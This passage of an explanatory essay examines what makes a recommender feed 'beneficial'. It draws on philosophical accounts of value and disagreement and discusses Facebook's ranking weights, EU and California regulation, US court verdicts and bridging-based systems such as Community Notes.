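Stray and colleagues tried to list the values that matter for recommender systems. They started with four sources: a survey of policy documents on AI ethics, a BBC research project on its users, a collection of well-being measures and a process for ethical design. They added ideas from the feminist ethic of care and from African philosophical traditions that emphasise the bonds between people, along with known problems such as polarisation. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit with about 100 member organisations,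 then surveyed about 40 people from those organisations. Each person chose a type of recommender system, such as social media or news, and rated how important each value was for it. The participants also discussed the values in small groups at a workshop, and the researchers revised the list in response.

The final list has 31 values, including usefulness, privacy, mental health, tradition and environmental sustainability. The researchers suggest an interpretation of each value, a way to measure it and, where they can, a design that might promote it, though they knew of none for social progress. They propose measuring connection, for example, by asking people whether they have friends to share their joys and sorrows with, and promoting it by recommending groups with similar interests.

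The researchers write that they were not looking for "global, universally applicable values", and they doubt a comprehensive list is possible. They describe several tensions between the values but don't rank them. Free expression conflicts with safety, for instance, because some users will feel threatened if others can post whatever they like. Thirty-one values make 465 pairs, and an engineer needs to know what to do when any pair conflicts. Two people could accept the whole list and still disagree about whether the bus timetable or the taunt to cyclists should come first, because one cares more about constructive discussion and the other about free expression. Stray and colleagues consider the lack of an agreed process for settling such conflicts a major open problem.

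The forty people surveyed, who work with AI organisations, can't represent billions of users. Civic engagement, tradition and environmental sustainability didn't come up as particularly relevant to online platforms in the survey or the literature, but the researchers note that the importance of these values varies a lot between cultures, so another forty people might have produced a rather different list. Surveying more people would make the list more representative, but respondents would still disagree about which values should come first.

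People agree more easily on vaguer definitions. Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet, in *‘AI for Social Good,’ is everywhere, but who is it good for?*, cite a count of 214 "responsible AI" initiatives and find that definitions of AI for social good are often "broad, aspirational, and hollow". One of their examples defines social good as achieving "human well-being on a large scale". The author who makes his living from outrage and his tired reader could both accept that definition, but they would disagree once somebody had to decide how much weight the ranking gives to replies. Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet would prefer to judge each system by its effects on disadvantaged groups. This standard is more informative, but someone who wants the largest total benefit has a reason to reject it.

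More than 100 researchers, officials and company employees from 13 countries contributed to a set of AI safety research priorities from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore. They call human disagreement about how AI systems should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem". That claim seems too pessimistic about disagreements over words and facts, but about right for conflicts of values. They think developers can still balance opposing views in ways people accept, as many institutions do by voting, though Arrow's theorem means no voting rule is free of faults. They also warn against "pluralism washing", in which technical methods for including many viewpoints distract from who has power over the system.

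### Contested or confused

People can argue about a word for centuries even when they know what they are talking about. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, explains this by imagining a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or judges. One team relies on speed, another on direction and another on spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they think it plays the game best, and they try to convert everyone else. Gallie thinks people use words such as "art" and "democracy" in the same way, and that no argument can settle their disputes even though each side has "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence".

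He gives seven conditions for such a concept. The table applies them to the word "beneficial" when people use it of feeds.

| Gallie's condition | Does "beneficial" meet it? |
|---|---|
| The word expresses approval of an achievement | Yes |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, since a feed can inform, amuse and connect people |
| People can reasonably put the parts in different orders of importance | Yes, as the models of democracy do for news |
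| Changing circumstances can alter what counts, in ways nobody can predict | Yes, as short videos and AI-written posts have done |
| Each side knows that others contest its use of the word, and has some grasp of their criteria | Often |
| All sides accept the authority of an original example | Doubtful |
| Competition between the sides plausibly helps to sustain or improve the achievement | Doubtful |

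The two doubtful answers matter because they concern the conditions Gallie uses to distinguish a contested concept from a merely confused one. Democrats of many kinds claim to continue a long tradition of revolts against inequality, and many look back to the French Revolution. No feed has that kind of authority. A journalist might take public-service broadcasting as the model, while someone who joined Facebook to keep up with school friends might take Facebook as it was then. They may be using "beneficial" to praise different achievements. Gallie allows art to have several traditions, so someone defending "beneficial" as a contested concept could allow feeds several models too, but a condition that loose would exclude very little.

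Platforms compete mostly for users' time and seldom over what makes a feed good. Gallie accepts that rivalry can hinder the activity it is supposed to improve, and he wonders whether the contest over "democracy" inflames conflict more than it develops democratic aims.

"Beneficial" on its own therefore looks less like "democracy" than like "the cause of right", which Gallie considers hopelessly vague. A narrower phrase such as "good news coverage" is more likely to be essentially contested. This is mildly encouraging, because people who are praising different things can give them different names. The journalist and the school friend could agree that one feed is better for news and the other for friendship, though they would still have to decide what goes at the top of a feed they share.

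### When neither feed is better

A single person can have trouble ranking two feeds even if she is clear about her values. Suppose one feed keeps a user well informed and another keeps her close to her friends. She has tried both and thinks neither is better. The two feeds aren't equally good either. If they were, any improvement to the first would make it better than the second, but she doesn't think that adding a slightly more accurate weather forecast would do that.

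Philosophers call this the small improvement argument. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) uses it to separate several ideas that people often confuse. Values are incommensurable if no common unit measures them. We can often compare such values without a unit, as when we see that a lifetime's achievement adds more to a person's well-being than a slice of apple pie. Two options are incomparable if no relation of value holds between them. Chang thinks incommensurable values are probably common, but she argues that neither incommensurability nor incomparability makes a choice hard. In a typical hard choice, the options are "on a par", meaning that they differ in value but the difference favours neither.

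A user who finds neither feed better may not know which one is, but Chang argues that people can be in the same position even when they have all the information they need. For example, someone can taste lemon sorbet and apple pie and find neither tastier, then add whipped cream to the pie and still find neither tastier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that other philosophers think "better" is vague in the way "bald" is, so there may be no definite answer about which feed is better. Boot argues that small improvements like the whipped cream are evidence of incomparability and don't support a fourth relation of value.

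To show that very different things are comparable, Chang imagines making one of them gradually worse. If we keep lowering the quality of the news feed, it eventually becomes clearly worse than the friends' feed. Chang thinks one small step can't make two comparable things incomparable, so the original feeds must be comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Similar reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains we remove, one at a time.

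Whichever side is right, ranking software that gives each option a single score cannot represent parity, because any two scores are either equal or one is larger. If both feeds score 10 and the weather forecast adds 0.1 to the news feed's score, the news feed ranks higher. Letting the user choose avoids this, because she can pick either feed without anyone having to claim that it is better.

Parity would also explain how two people can keep preferring different feeds without either being at fault. In the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, which the Encyclopedia describes, one thing is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and two things are on a par if reason permits us to prefer either. If the two feeds are on a par, a user can reasonably prefer the news feed but would be mistaken to claim that it is better for everyone.

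### Defining benefit by a measurement

A company might try to avoid these difficulties by defining "beneficial" as something it can measure, such as raising users' average life satisfaction. G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) gives a famous argument against definitions of this kind. We can sensibly ask whether a feed that raises life satisfaction is beneficial, perhaps because we suspect that it satisfies people by telling them comforting lies. If "beneficial" meant "raises life satisfaction", this question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. So the two expressions don't mean the same thing. The same argument applies to hours of sleep, scores on a news quiz or any other measurement.

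This is called the open question argument. Moore applied it to the word "good", but it works equally well for words such as "right" and "duty", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy*. Some philosophers still build on the argument, while others dismiss it as a crude fallacy.

If the argument works, a company can't settle what is beneficial by appealing to the meaning of the word. But someone might still discover that benefit is life satisfaction, or a certain kind of satisfaction, because two expressions with different meanings can refer to the same thing. People who understood the word "water" could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it was. A correct definition can also surprise people who know the word well, so that they doubt it at first.

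Moore's argument also lets companies stipulate their own definitions. Moore wanted to know the nature of what "good" ordinarily stands for, not to propose a new use for the word. A company can declare that "beneficial" in its reports means "raises life satisfaction", and anyone can then check whether a feed is beneficial in that sense. But the company can't use that definition as evidence that feeds that raise life satisfaction are good for people.

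### Disagreement and moral facts

A definition of "beneficial" could be correct even though people disagree about it. In the 1850s doctors disagreed about whether cholera spread through water, and the ones who thought it did were right. Whether anyone may impose a definition on others is a separate question, since a government may have no right to make people practise a religion even if that religion is true.

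The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the best-known argument from disagreement to the absence of moral facts in 1977. We can set it out as follows:

1. People in different societies and groups disagree deeply and persistently about what is good and right.
2. The best explanation is that their values reflect the ways of life they take part in. It is less plausible that some people perceive moral facts and the rest perceive them badly.
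3. If we don't need moral facts to explain people's values, and have no other good reason to believe in them, we should conclude that there are none.
4. So we should conclude that there are no moral facts.

Scientists disagree too, but Mackie thought they do so because they draw uncertain conclusions from too little evidence, whereas people seem to approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies. Similarly, a journalist may think feeds should inform people because she has spent her life informing them. Mackie also argued that moral facts would be very strange, since merely knowing them would have to give people a reason to act. He used this argument to support the claim that we have no other reason to believe in such facts.

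Moral realists, who believe that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, can challenge each premise. Many seemingly moral disagreements come from unclear words, disputed facts or conflicting interests, all common in disputes about feeds. People also agree about a great deal. Hardly anyone would defend a feed that encouraged children to drink bleach. David Enoch, a prominent realist, adds that disagreement has other good explanations, since moral questions are hard and the answers often affect people's interests, which can distort their judgment. An executive whose bonus depends on viewing time has a motive to believe that long sessions are good for users. Enoch also thinks we have a separate reason to believe in moral facts, because anyone seriously deciding what to do has to assume that some answers are better than others.

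Realists can also point out that philosophers persistently disagree about whether moral facts exist, so if persistent disagreement showed that a question has no answer, this question would have none either. That reply doesn't refute Mackie's argument, which depends on what best explains the disagreement, not on disagreement alone. His argument provides some evidence against moral facts, but how much depends on how many disagreements would remain if people agreed on the facts and the meanings of their words and set aside their interests, and nobody has measured that.

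Relativists and expressivists agree with Mackie that there are no independent moral facts, but they don't share his view that ordinary moral claims are false. Relativists think "this feed is beneficial" can be true by one community's standards and false by another's. This explains why the dispute lasts, but it makes it hard to see what the two communities disagree about, since both can be right. Expressivists think that someone who calls a feed beneficial is expressing approval of it, not describing it. Two people can then disagree as they might about where to go on holiday together, by having attitudes that they can't both act on. Expressivists can also explain Moore's open question, because no description of a feed's effects commits anyone to approving of it. But they have difficulty explaining sentences such as "if this feed is beneficial, we should keep it", which a person can accept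 without approving of the feed.

Enoch argues against treating moral disagreements as mere clashes of attitude. Suppose two people run a shared feed, and one likes cat pictures while the other likes dog pictures. They should treat their tastes as equally important and perhaps take turns. But if one of them wants to post videos that humiliate a disabled child, the other shouldn't offer to take turns. Enoch argues that if both conflicts were only between attitudes, the same impartial compromise would be right in both. An expressivist can reply that we also have attitudes about which conflicts call for compromise, and that we strongly disapprove of compromising over cruelty.

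This debate matters less than it may seem. Mackie accepted that judgments made by an agreed standard can be true or false, as when judges award prizes at a sheepdog trial. If a network adopts longer sleep as its standard, a feed can be better by that standard even if there are no moral facts. But Mackie denied that anything beyond people's own aims and attitudes could make longer sleep the right standard to adopt.

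### Reasonable disagreement

Even if the realists are right, and there is a correct account of well-being in which knowledge matters more than amusement, a government might still lack a good justification for making every feed follow it. John Rawls explained why in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought that people in a free society who reason carefully and in good faith will go on disagreeing about what makes a life good. The evidence is complicated, the concepts are vague in difficult cases, and people who agree about what is relevant give it different weights. Their experiences also influence their judgment. A woman who found her first real friends online will probably see social networks differently from one whose classmates bullied her there, even if both reason well.

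Rawls thought that citizens who use state power over each other owe one another reasons that all of them could reasonably accept, at least on the most basic political questions. "Knowledge matters more than amusement" fails this test as a basis for coercion, even if it is true, because a reasonable person can reject it. Rawls was careful not to claim that no view of the good life is true, because many citizens believe that theirs is and could hardly accept a political principle based on denying it.

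A definition can be justifiable under this test even if some people reject it. An owner who rejects a definition only because it would reduce his profits isn't offering a reason that others could accept, and neither is someone who rejects it because he thinks members of another race don't deserve to be heard.

Some philosophers think Rawls asks for too much restraint. If the correct account of well-being implies that a feed is ruining people's lives, it seems perverse for a government to do nothing because some reasonable people reject the account. Rawls's supporters can answer that the worst harms, such as suicide and fraud, are bad on almost any reasonable view, so a government can act against them without choosing between theories of the good life. A harder problem, raised by critics such as Jeremy Waldron, is that reasonable people also disagree about justice and free speech, so a strict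 version of Rawls's test might leave the state unable to justify anything. Rawls expected reasonable citizens to agree at least on basic rights and liberties, but they can agree on a right to free speech and still dispute whether it covers a misleading headline about a vaccine.

Rawls's argument is also about political power, and a company that ranks posts can't fine or imprison anyone. A religious publisher may build a feed around its own idea of a good life, and people who dislike it can read something else. That defence is weaker for a large network whose users would lose touch with their friends if they left without them. The harder it is to leave, the stronger the case for asking the company to justify its ranking with reasons that its users could accept.

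Even for governments, Rawls's argument counts mainly against definitions that depend on a complete view of how to live. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists could all support a law requiring platforms to let users turn off personalised ranking, for example, without agreeing on what "beneficial" means. The hedonist may want to avoid posts that make her miserable, the desire theorist to get what she asked for, and the objective list theorist to protect her time with her family.

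## Working definitions set by companies, laws and agreed procedures

Platforms have to rank posts and judges have to decide cases before people agree on what is good, so they adopt a working definition, which only has to be precise enough to act on. A company can choose a quantity to maximise, a legislature can list harms or restrict features, and a court can decide whether a company wronged a particular person. People can also agree on a procedure for deciding, in the hope that those who lose will accept the result.

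### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook adopted a new goal for its news feed, which it called "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that the feed would favour posts that got people talking to friends and family, and show fewer posts from businesses and news organisations. He cited research suggesting that using social media to connect with people is good for well-being, while passively reading articles or watching videos may not be. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

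Facebook's engineers couldn't maximise meaning directly, so they gave points to several kinds of interaction. The Wall Street Journal published the point values in September 2021, using internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

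The software also adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Suppose it predicts that a holiday photo will get 100 likes and one long comment, and that a rumour about the town's water will get 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and five long comments. Before any adjustment, the photo scores 100 + 30 = 130 and the rumour scores 20 + 50 + 150 = 220. The rumour would rank higher even if angry reactions were worth nothing, because its comments alone score 150.

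Under this scoring, a long message of condolence earned the same points as a long insult, and a post that people found useful but read without responding earned none. The Journal reported that the change also had a commercial motive, since users had been commenting and posting less during 2017 and staff feared they might eventually leave.

Facebook's researchers soon warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now spread better. One Polish party's staff estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, according to documents the Washington Post described in October 2021.

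The company changed the weights several times. It cut the angry reaction from five points to four in 2018, cut all the reactions to 1.5 in 2020, and gave anger no weight in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook hardly changed. In 2020 Facebook also stopped boosting political and health posts based on how likely they were to spread through long chains of reshares. The Journal reported that Zuckerberg didn't want to extend this change to other subjects if it would noticeably reduce the company's measure of meaningful social interactions, although his staff thought extending it would make the feed better. In 2021 Facebook said it would give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts, and in January 2025 it said it would start recommending more political content again.

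Facebook told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames the 2018 change for polarisation in general, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint in the documents that the points rewarded posts the company's own staff considered bad. The documents are also limited as evidence, because Haugen was a critic who chose what to copy, and we can't tell from a correlation between anger and misinformation how much of either the new formula caused.

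### Systemic risks in the EU

Legislators can set a limit on what a company may maximise without saying what it should maximise instead. The EU's Digital Services Act takes this approach. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to look for "systemic risks" and reduce them. Article 34 lists four groups:

1. the spread of illegal content;
2. negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of the child;
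3. negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
4. negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

Platforms must consider how the design of their recommender systems affects these risks, and Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them.

The Act doesn't define "systemic risk" or "civic discourse", so a participatory theorist could call a feed that shows almost no news a negative effect on civic discourse, while a liberal might see nothing wrong with it. The Act also gives no rule for weighing the listed risks against each other, although removing a false health claim may protect public health while restricting free expression. Because the list contains only risks, a feed can comply with the Act without doing anyone much good.

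Since the Act sets no thresholds, each platform first sets its own. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok did this in its 2025 risk report. The company recognises that a long run of similar videos may harm people even if each video follows its rules. It uses software to space similar videos out, but TikTok doesn't say in the report how much repetition it tolerates. It rates this risk only as part of a category that also includes long sessions and comparing oneself with others. The category is rated "Medium-High" before such measures and "Medium" after them. Isola points out that part of the evidence for the lower rating is the number of rule-breaking videos TikTok removed. Removals can't show whether the spacing works, because the spacing applies to videos that break no rules.

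On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches it. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes users who interact with videos about sadness or body image and then get more and more of them. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

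The Commission also suggested remedies, which come closer to defining a good feed than anything in Article 34. It objects that TikTok gives viewing time more weight than a user's explicit request to see less of something. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences and stop using viewing time as a signal, which in effect puts stated preference above revealed preference. That would probably help a user who keeps watching videos she wishes she could avoid. But as Milli and colleagues found with political tweets, a feed built on stated preferences can show people less from their political opponents, which could harm the civic discourse that the same Act protects.

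Enforcement is slow. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that by December 2026 the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings under the Act and fined three companies: AliExpress €550 million, Temu €200 million and X €120 million. X was fined over matters such as its paid blue ticks and advertising records, not its ranking. Preliminary findings on addictive design, against TikTok in February and Facebook and Instagram in July, had not led to fines. In September, 52 members of the European Parliament complained that American courts were moving faster. A Commission spokesman answered that the American case against Meta had taken three years and the Commission had reached the same conclusions in two, according to Eunews (2026). The Commission says its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services, not fines for their own sake.

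### California's definition of an addictive feed

California's law SB 976 bars platforms from giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" unless a parent consents. A court can apply the law's definition of this term without measuring harm. It covers feeds that recommend or prioritise other users' posts based on information about the user or her device, with exceptions such as search results and posts from accounts she has asked to follow. The law also limits a minor's feed to an hour a day by default.

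This definition doesn't require a feed to be addictive or harmful. A feed that recommends videos about fractions to a 15-year-old because she likes them is addictive under the statute, but a feed that shows posts in date order from twenty accounts she follows isn't, even if those accounts taunt her classmates and she reads them until three in the morning. The rule is easy to check, but it restricts some harmless feeds and leaves some harmful ones unrestricted. Its supporters can reply that many safety laws work this way. Speed limits also apply to careful drivers, and we accept them because judging each driver's care would be much harder.

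Meta, TikTok and Google argued that the law violates their right to free speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila declined to block the law while the case continues. He accepted that a platform expresses a view when it bans content, such as videos about self-harm, but wrote that personalisation is different because it is "merely a mirror" of what users seem to be interested in. He gave the example of a platform that shows someone cat videos because software predicts she will watch them, not because its directors think cats are good (Stanciuc, 2026, *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*).

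Comparing ranking to a mirror is misleading, because a mirror has no setting like X's reply weight, which can put either a bus timetable or a taunt first for the same user with the same predicted reactions. But Davila had to decide whether a feed expresses a message, and a feed can depend on value judgments without expressing one, just as a restaurant that puts more salt in its soup has judged what is good without expressing a message.

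The companies also struggle to keep their arguments consistent. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, the more a feed is the platform's own expression, the stronger its claim under the First Amendment and the weaker its claim under Section 230. Davila has refused to suspend enforcement during the companies' appeal, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, will probably hear arguments in spring 2027.

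The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) that the law stops teenagers from receiving recommended posts from other users. A second California law, AB 1709, goes further by banning addictive feeds and autoplay for under-16s even if their parents consent. In November 2026 Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate lawsuits against it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026), TikTok's lawyers describe a mother whose consent would no longer count. She has set a 30-minute limit and is happy for her daughter to discover musicians and science teachers through the feed.

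### What the American courts decided

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their products. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known in court as K.G.M., said using them compulsively as a child had caused her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia. The companies have to pay her $3 million in compensation and $3 million as punishment (Computer Weekly, *What an LA County Court case means for the future*). Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial. Hers was the first of about 1,600 linked cases to reach a verdict, so it may influence what the companies offer the other plaintiffs. Meta and Google are appealing.

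A negligence claim asks whether a company failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure harmed the person suing. It doesn't ask whether the product does more good than harm overall. Judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that sank. Let $B$ be the burden of a precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. A company that skips the precaution is negligent if

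$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose a feed gives a million teenagers enjoyment worth $50 million a year, and its night-time autoplay gives each of them a 1 in 10,000 chance of an injury worth $30,000. The expected loss is 100 injuries, or $3 million. Leaving autoplay on at night is negligent if turning it off would prevent all the injuries and cost $1 million, including the lost enjoyment, even though the feed does far more good than harm. If turning it off would cost $5 million, leaving it on is not negligent, and the hundred injured teenagers have no claim. The test also misses small losses that affect everyone. A feed that makes each user slightly worse informed may do great damage in total without giving any of them a case worth bringing.

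The verdict is consistent with the small average effects in the deactivation experiments, because a few people can be seriously harmed even when the average effect is small. The jury had to decide only whether K.G.M. was one of them, so the verdict is poor evidence about what Instagram does to most of its users.

Critics think the legal theory behind the verdict is a mistake. Section 230 would normally have blocked a claim about harmful posts, but the trial judge let the case proceed because it concerned the design of the apps. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that nobody would get addicted to an Instagram that showed only videos of paint drying, even if it had the same infinite scroll and autoplay. He concludes that the harm comes from content, and that the verdict makes platforms liable for how they present other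 people's speech. Every website has to present posts in some order, so he fears such lawsuits will reach small forums that can't afford to defend themselves.

The example shows that design does no harm without content, but it doesn't show that design makes no difference. An architect may be to blame when someone falls on a steep staircase, even though the staircase hurts nobody while the house is empty. Masnick's worry about small forums is harder to answer, because a forum's owner can't know in advance what a jury will decide was reasonable after the harm has happened.

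A court in New Mexico used two other legal ideas against Meta. In March 2026 a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for breaking consumer protection law by misrepresenting how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young users. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance, a claim states have traditionally used against people who block roads or pollute rivers, and ordered it to pay another $567 million. He compared the platforms to a factory whose pollution spreads to families, schools and hospitals (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). Under nuisance law, a court can therefore count losses to people without accounts, which X's ranking formula leaves out. Meta replied that it had not interfered with any public right comparable to clean air or water, and that teenagers in the state use other platforms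 too. The second reply resembles the defence that a platform's reader would have seen the same false story elsewhere that evening.

Biedscheid ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, along with warnings and restrictions on notifications. He declined to order changes to Meta's algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay, citing Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that nobody yet knows how well the measures would work. Meta said it would appeal.

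Later in August Meta settled with dozens of other states for up to $17.1 billion. IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* lists the terms, which include a default limit of two hours a day for under-18s and an optional feed without algorithmic ranking for teenagers. Part of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok taking similar steps, and neither has agreed. In separate federal litigation over addiction, the Ninth Circuit refused in August to hear an early appeal by Meta. The court held that Section 230 can protect a company from liability but not from having to face a lawsuit, as Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports.

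American authorities have chosen three different daily limits for teenagers: one hour by default in SB 976, two in the settlement and about three in New Mexico. Each is a compromise that could be written into an order. The experiments on leaving social media can't show which limit is right, because they don't identify a point at which use becomes harmful.

### Fair principles in place of true ones

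People who lose by a company's or court's decision can ask why they should accept it. The philosopher Iason Gabriel addresses this question for AI systems in general in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He argues that designers shouldn't try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. No existing theory is likely to contain the whole truth, since each of the main ones gives implausible answers in some cases or no clear answer at all. Even if designers found the true theory, they couldn't prove it to everyone, because reasonable people would go on disagreeing. Building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on those who reject it, which he thinks could become a form of domination.

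Gabriel proposes that designers look for principles people could accept as fair while keeping their own values. They could look for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. Gabriel thinks human rights may be an example. Some people support them because they consider life sacred, and others because rights have proved a good way to prevent suffering. He also cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found agreement on five principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy.

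He acknowledges that rights give limited guidance. Rights against being harmed have wide support around the world, but they only rule out certain actions. Rights to receive things, such as education or health care, would give designers goals, but they have less support. A right to safety could keep threats against cyclists out of a feed but, like a ban on false posts, it doesn't determine how to order the remaining posts.

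Gabriel also considers asking what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Rawls thought they would protect the worst off, whereas Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to argue for the highest average welfare. So the veil makes a choice impartial, but it doesn't determine how much risk people would take. Another option is to combine people's actual views through voting or deliberation, which brings back the difficulties Arrow identified.

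In later work, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that making AI systems "helpful, honest and harmless" isn't enough, because these words give too little guidance when a system affects many parties. They propose "the Fair Treatment of Claims" instead (Gabriel 2025, *A Matter of Principle?*).

### Ranking by agreement across divides

Bridging-based ranking builds such a procedure into the feed. The researcher Aviv Ovadya popularised the term in 2022 for systems that favour posts approved of by people on different sides. A simple version multiplies the approval rates in two opposed groups. Suppose 90% of one group and 10% of the other approve of an angry post, while 45% of each approve of a report on road repairs. If the groups are the same size, the angry post has higher average approval (50% against 45%). But its product is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while the report's is 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.20, so bridging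 ranks the report first.

Community Notes, the best-known system of this kind, chooses which corrections to show under posts but doesn't rank the posts themselves. It began on Twitter (now X) in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system, for which Meta first used X's published algorithm.

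A volunteer first writes a note on a post that she considers misleading, usually with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). In the basic version, software then looks for numbers that best predict every rating, using the formula

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\hat r_{un}$ is the predicted rating that user $u$ gives note $n$, $\mu$ is a general average, and $i_u$ is higher for users who rate generously. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The number $i_n$ measures how helpful people find the note after the software has allowed for their viewpoints. X shows the note to everyone if $i_n$ reaches about 0.40.

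The software chooses the numbers to minimise the squared errors plus a penalty for large values:

$$\sum_{u,n} (r_{un} - \hat r_{un})^2 + \lambda_i(\mu^2 + i_u^2 + i_n^2) + \lambda_f(f_u^2 + f_n^2)$$

In X's published version, $\lambda_i$ is 0.15 and $\lambda_f$ is 0.03. The penalty on $i_n$ is thus five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoints, so the software attributes praise to shared viewpoint wherever it can. A note gets a high $i_n$ only if people who disagree with each other about most other notes praise it.

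Suppose $\mu$ is 0.3, the raters are neither generous nor strict, and they belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1.

| Note | $i_n$ | $f_n$ | Predicted rating, camp +1 | Predicted rating, camp −1 | Average if 90% of raters are from camp +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.88 |
| Bridging | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

A simple average would rank the partisan note higher because it has more supporters. Community Notes shows only the bridging note. This makes it hard for one camp to win by recruiting more raters, as long as the software detects that they rate alike. The software infers the camps from the ratings alone, using whatever division best explains them, which is often political but needn't be.

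The notes that X shows are mostly accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. A 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA found about 97% of 205 notes on that subject entirely accurate, although only about half cited highly credible sources. Their slowness is a bigger weakness. Slaughter, Peytavin, Ugander and Saveski tracked about 40,000 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes, and estimated in 2025 that a note reduced a post's subsequent reposts by 46%. Over the post's whole life the reduction was only about 11%, because most of the reposting happened before the note appeared.

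Most notes never appear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X once sued, looked at 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. It reported that X had not shown those notes to all users on 209 of the posts. The group chose the posts and judged the notes' accuracy itself, so the exact share is open to question. But the algorithm's design makes this kind of result likely, because notes on the most divisive claims have the least chance of winning support from both camps.

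The main objection is that agreement between the camps doesn't make a note accurate. If both camps share a mistake, the algorithm can give a high score to a note that repeats it. If one camp rejects a well-established fact, an accurate note about that fact stays hidden. Defenders can reply that X doesn't claim to certify truth, and that a note only one side trusts would do little to persuade the other. The JAMA result also suggests that requiring agreement filters out many errors, perhaps because raters who are eager to find fault check the sources.

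The 0.40 threshold, like the cut-off for removing false posts, reflects a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. Raising the threshold would let fewer bad notes through but hide more good ones.

Bridging can also work against small groups, such as the beekeepers in the example of the three feeds. A critical theorist would expect it to work against an evicted family's complaint too, if comfortable people in both parties would rather not read it.

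### Citizens and users as designers

A citizen forum lets people discuss what a platform's options should be, rather than only rate options that somebody else has written. Organisers usually choose participants at random to match the population by age, sex and region. They hear from experts with different views, discuss the question in small groups and then vote or make recommendations. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Building democracy into recommender systems will require new tools and frameworks* reports that Jonathan Stray told a conference he favours using such "mini-publics" to set policies for recommender systems, because he thinks companies and governments both have biased views about regulation. Taylor Owen, who has run citizens' assemblies on digital policy, told the same conference that people often arrive expecting to disagree and reach a reasonable middle ground. He added that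 some popular proposals, such as requiring real names, can do harm as well as good.

Random selection represents large groups well and small ones badly. If a group makes up 0.5% of users, a forum of 150 people chosen purely at random has about a 47% chance of including none of them. Organisers can reserve places for such groups, but they must first decide which groups deserve them.

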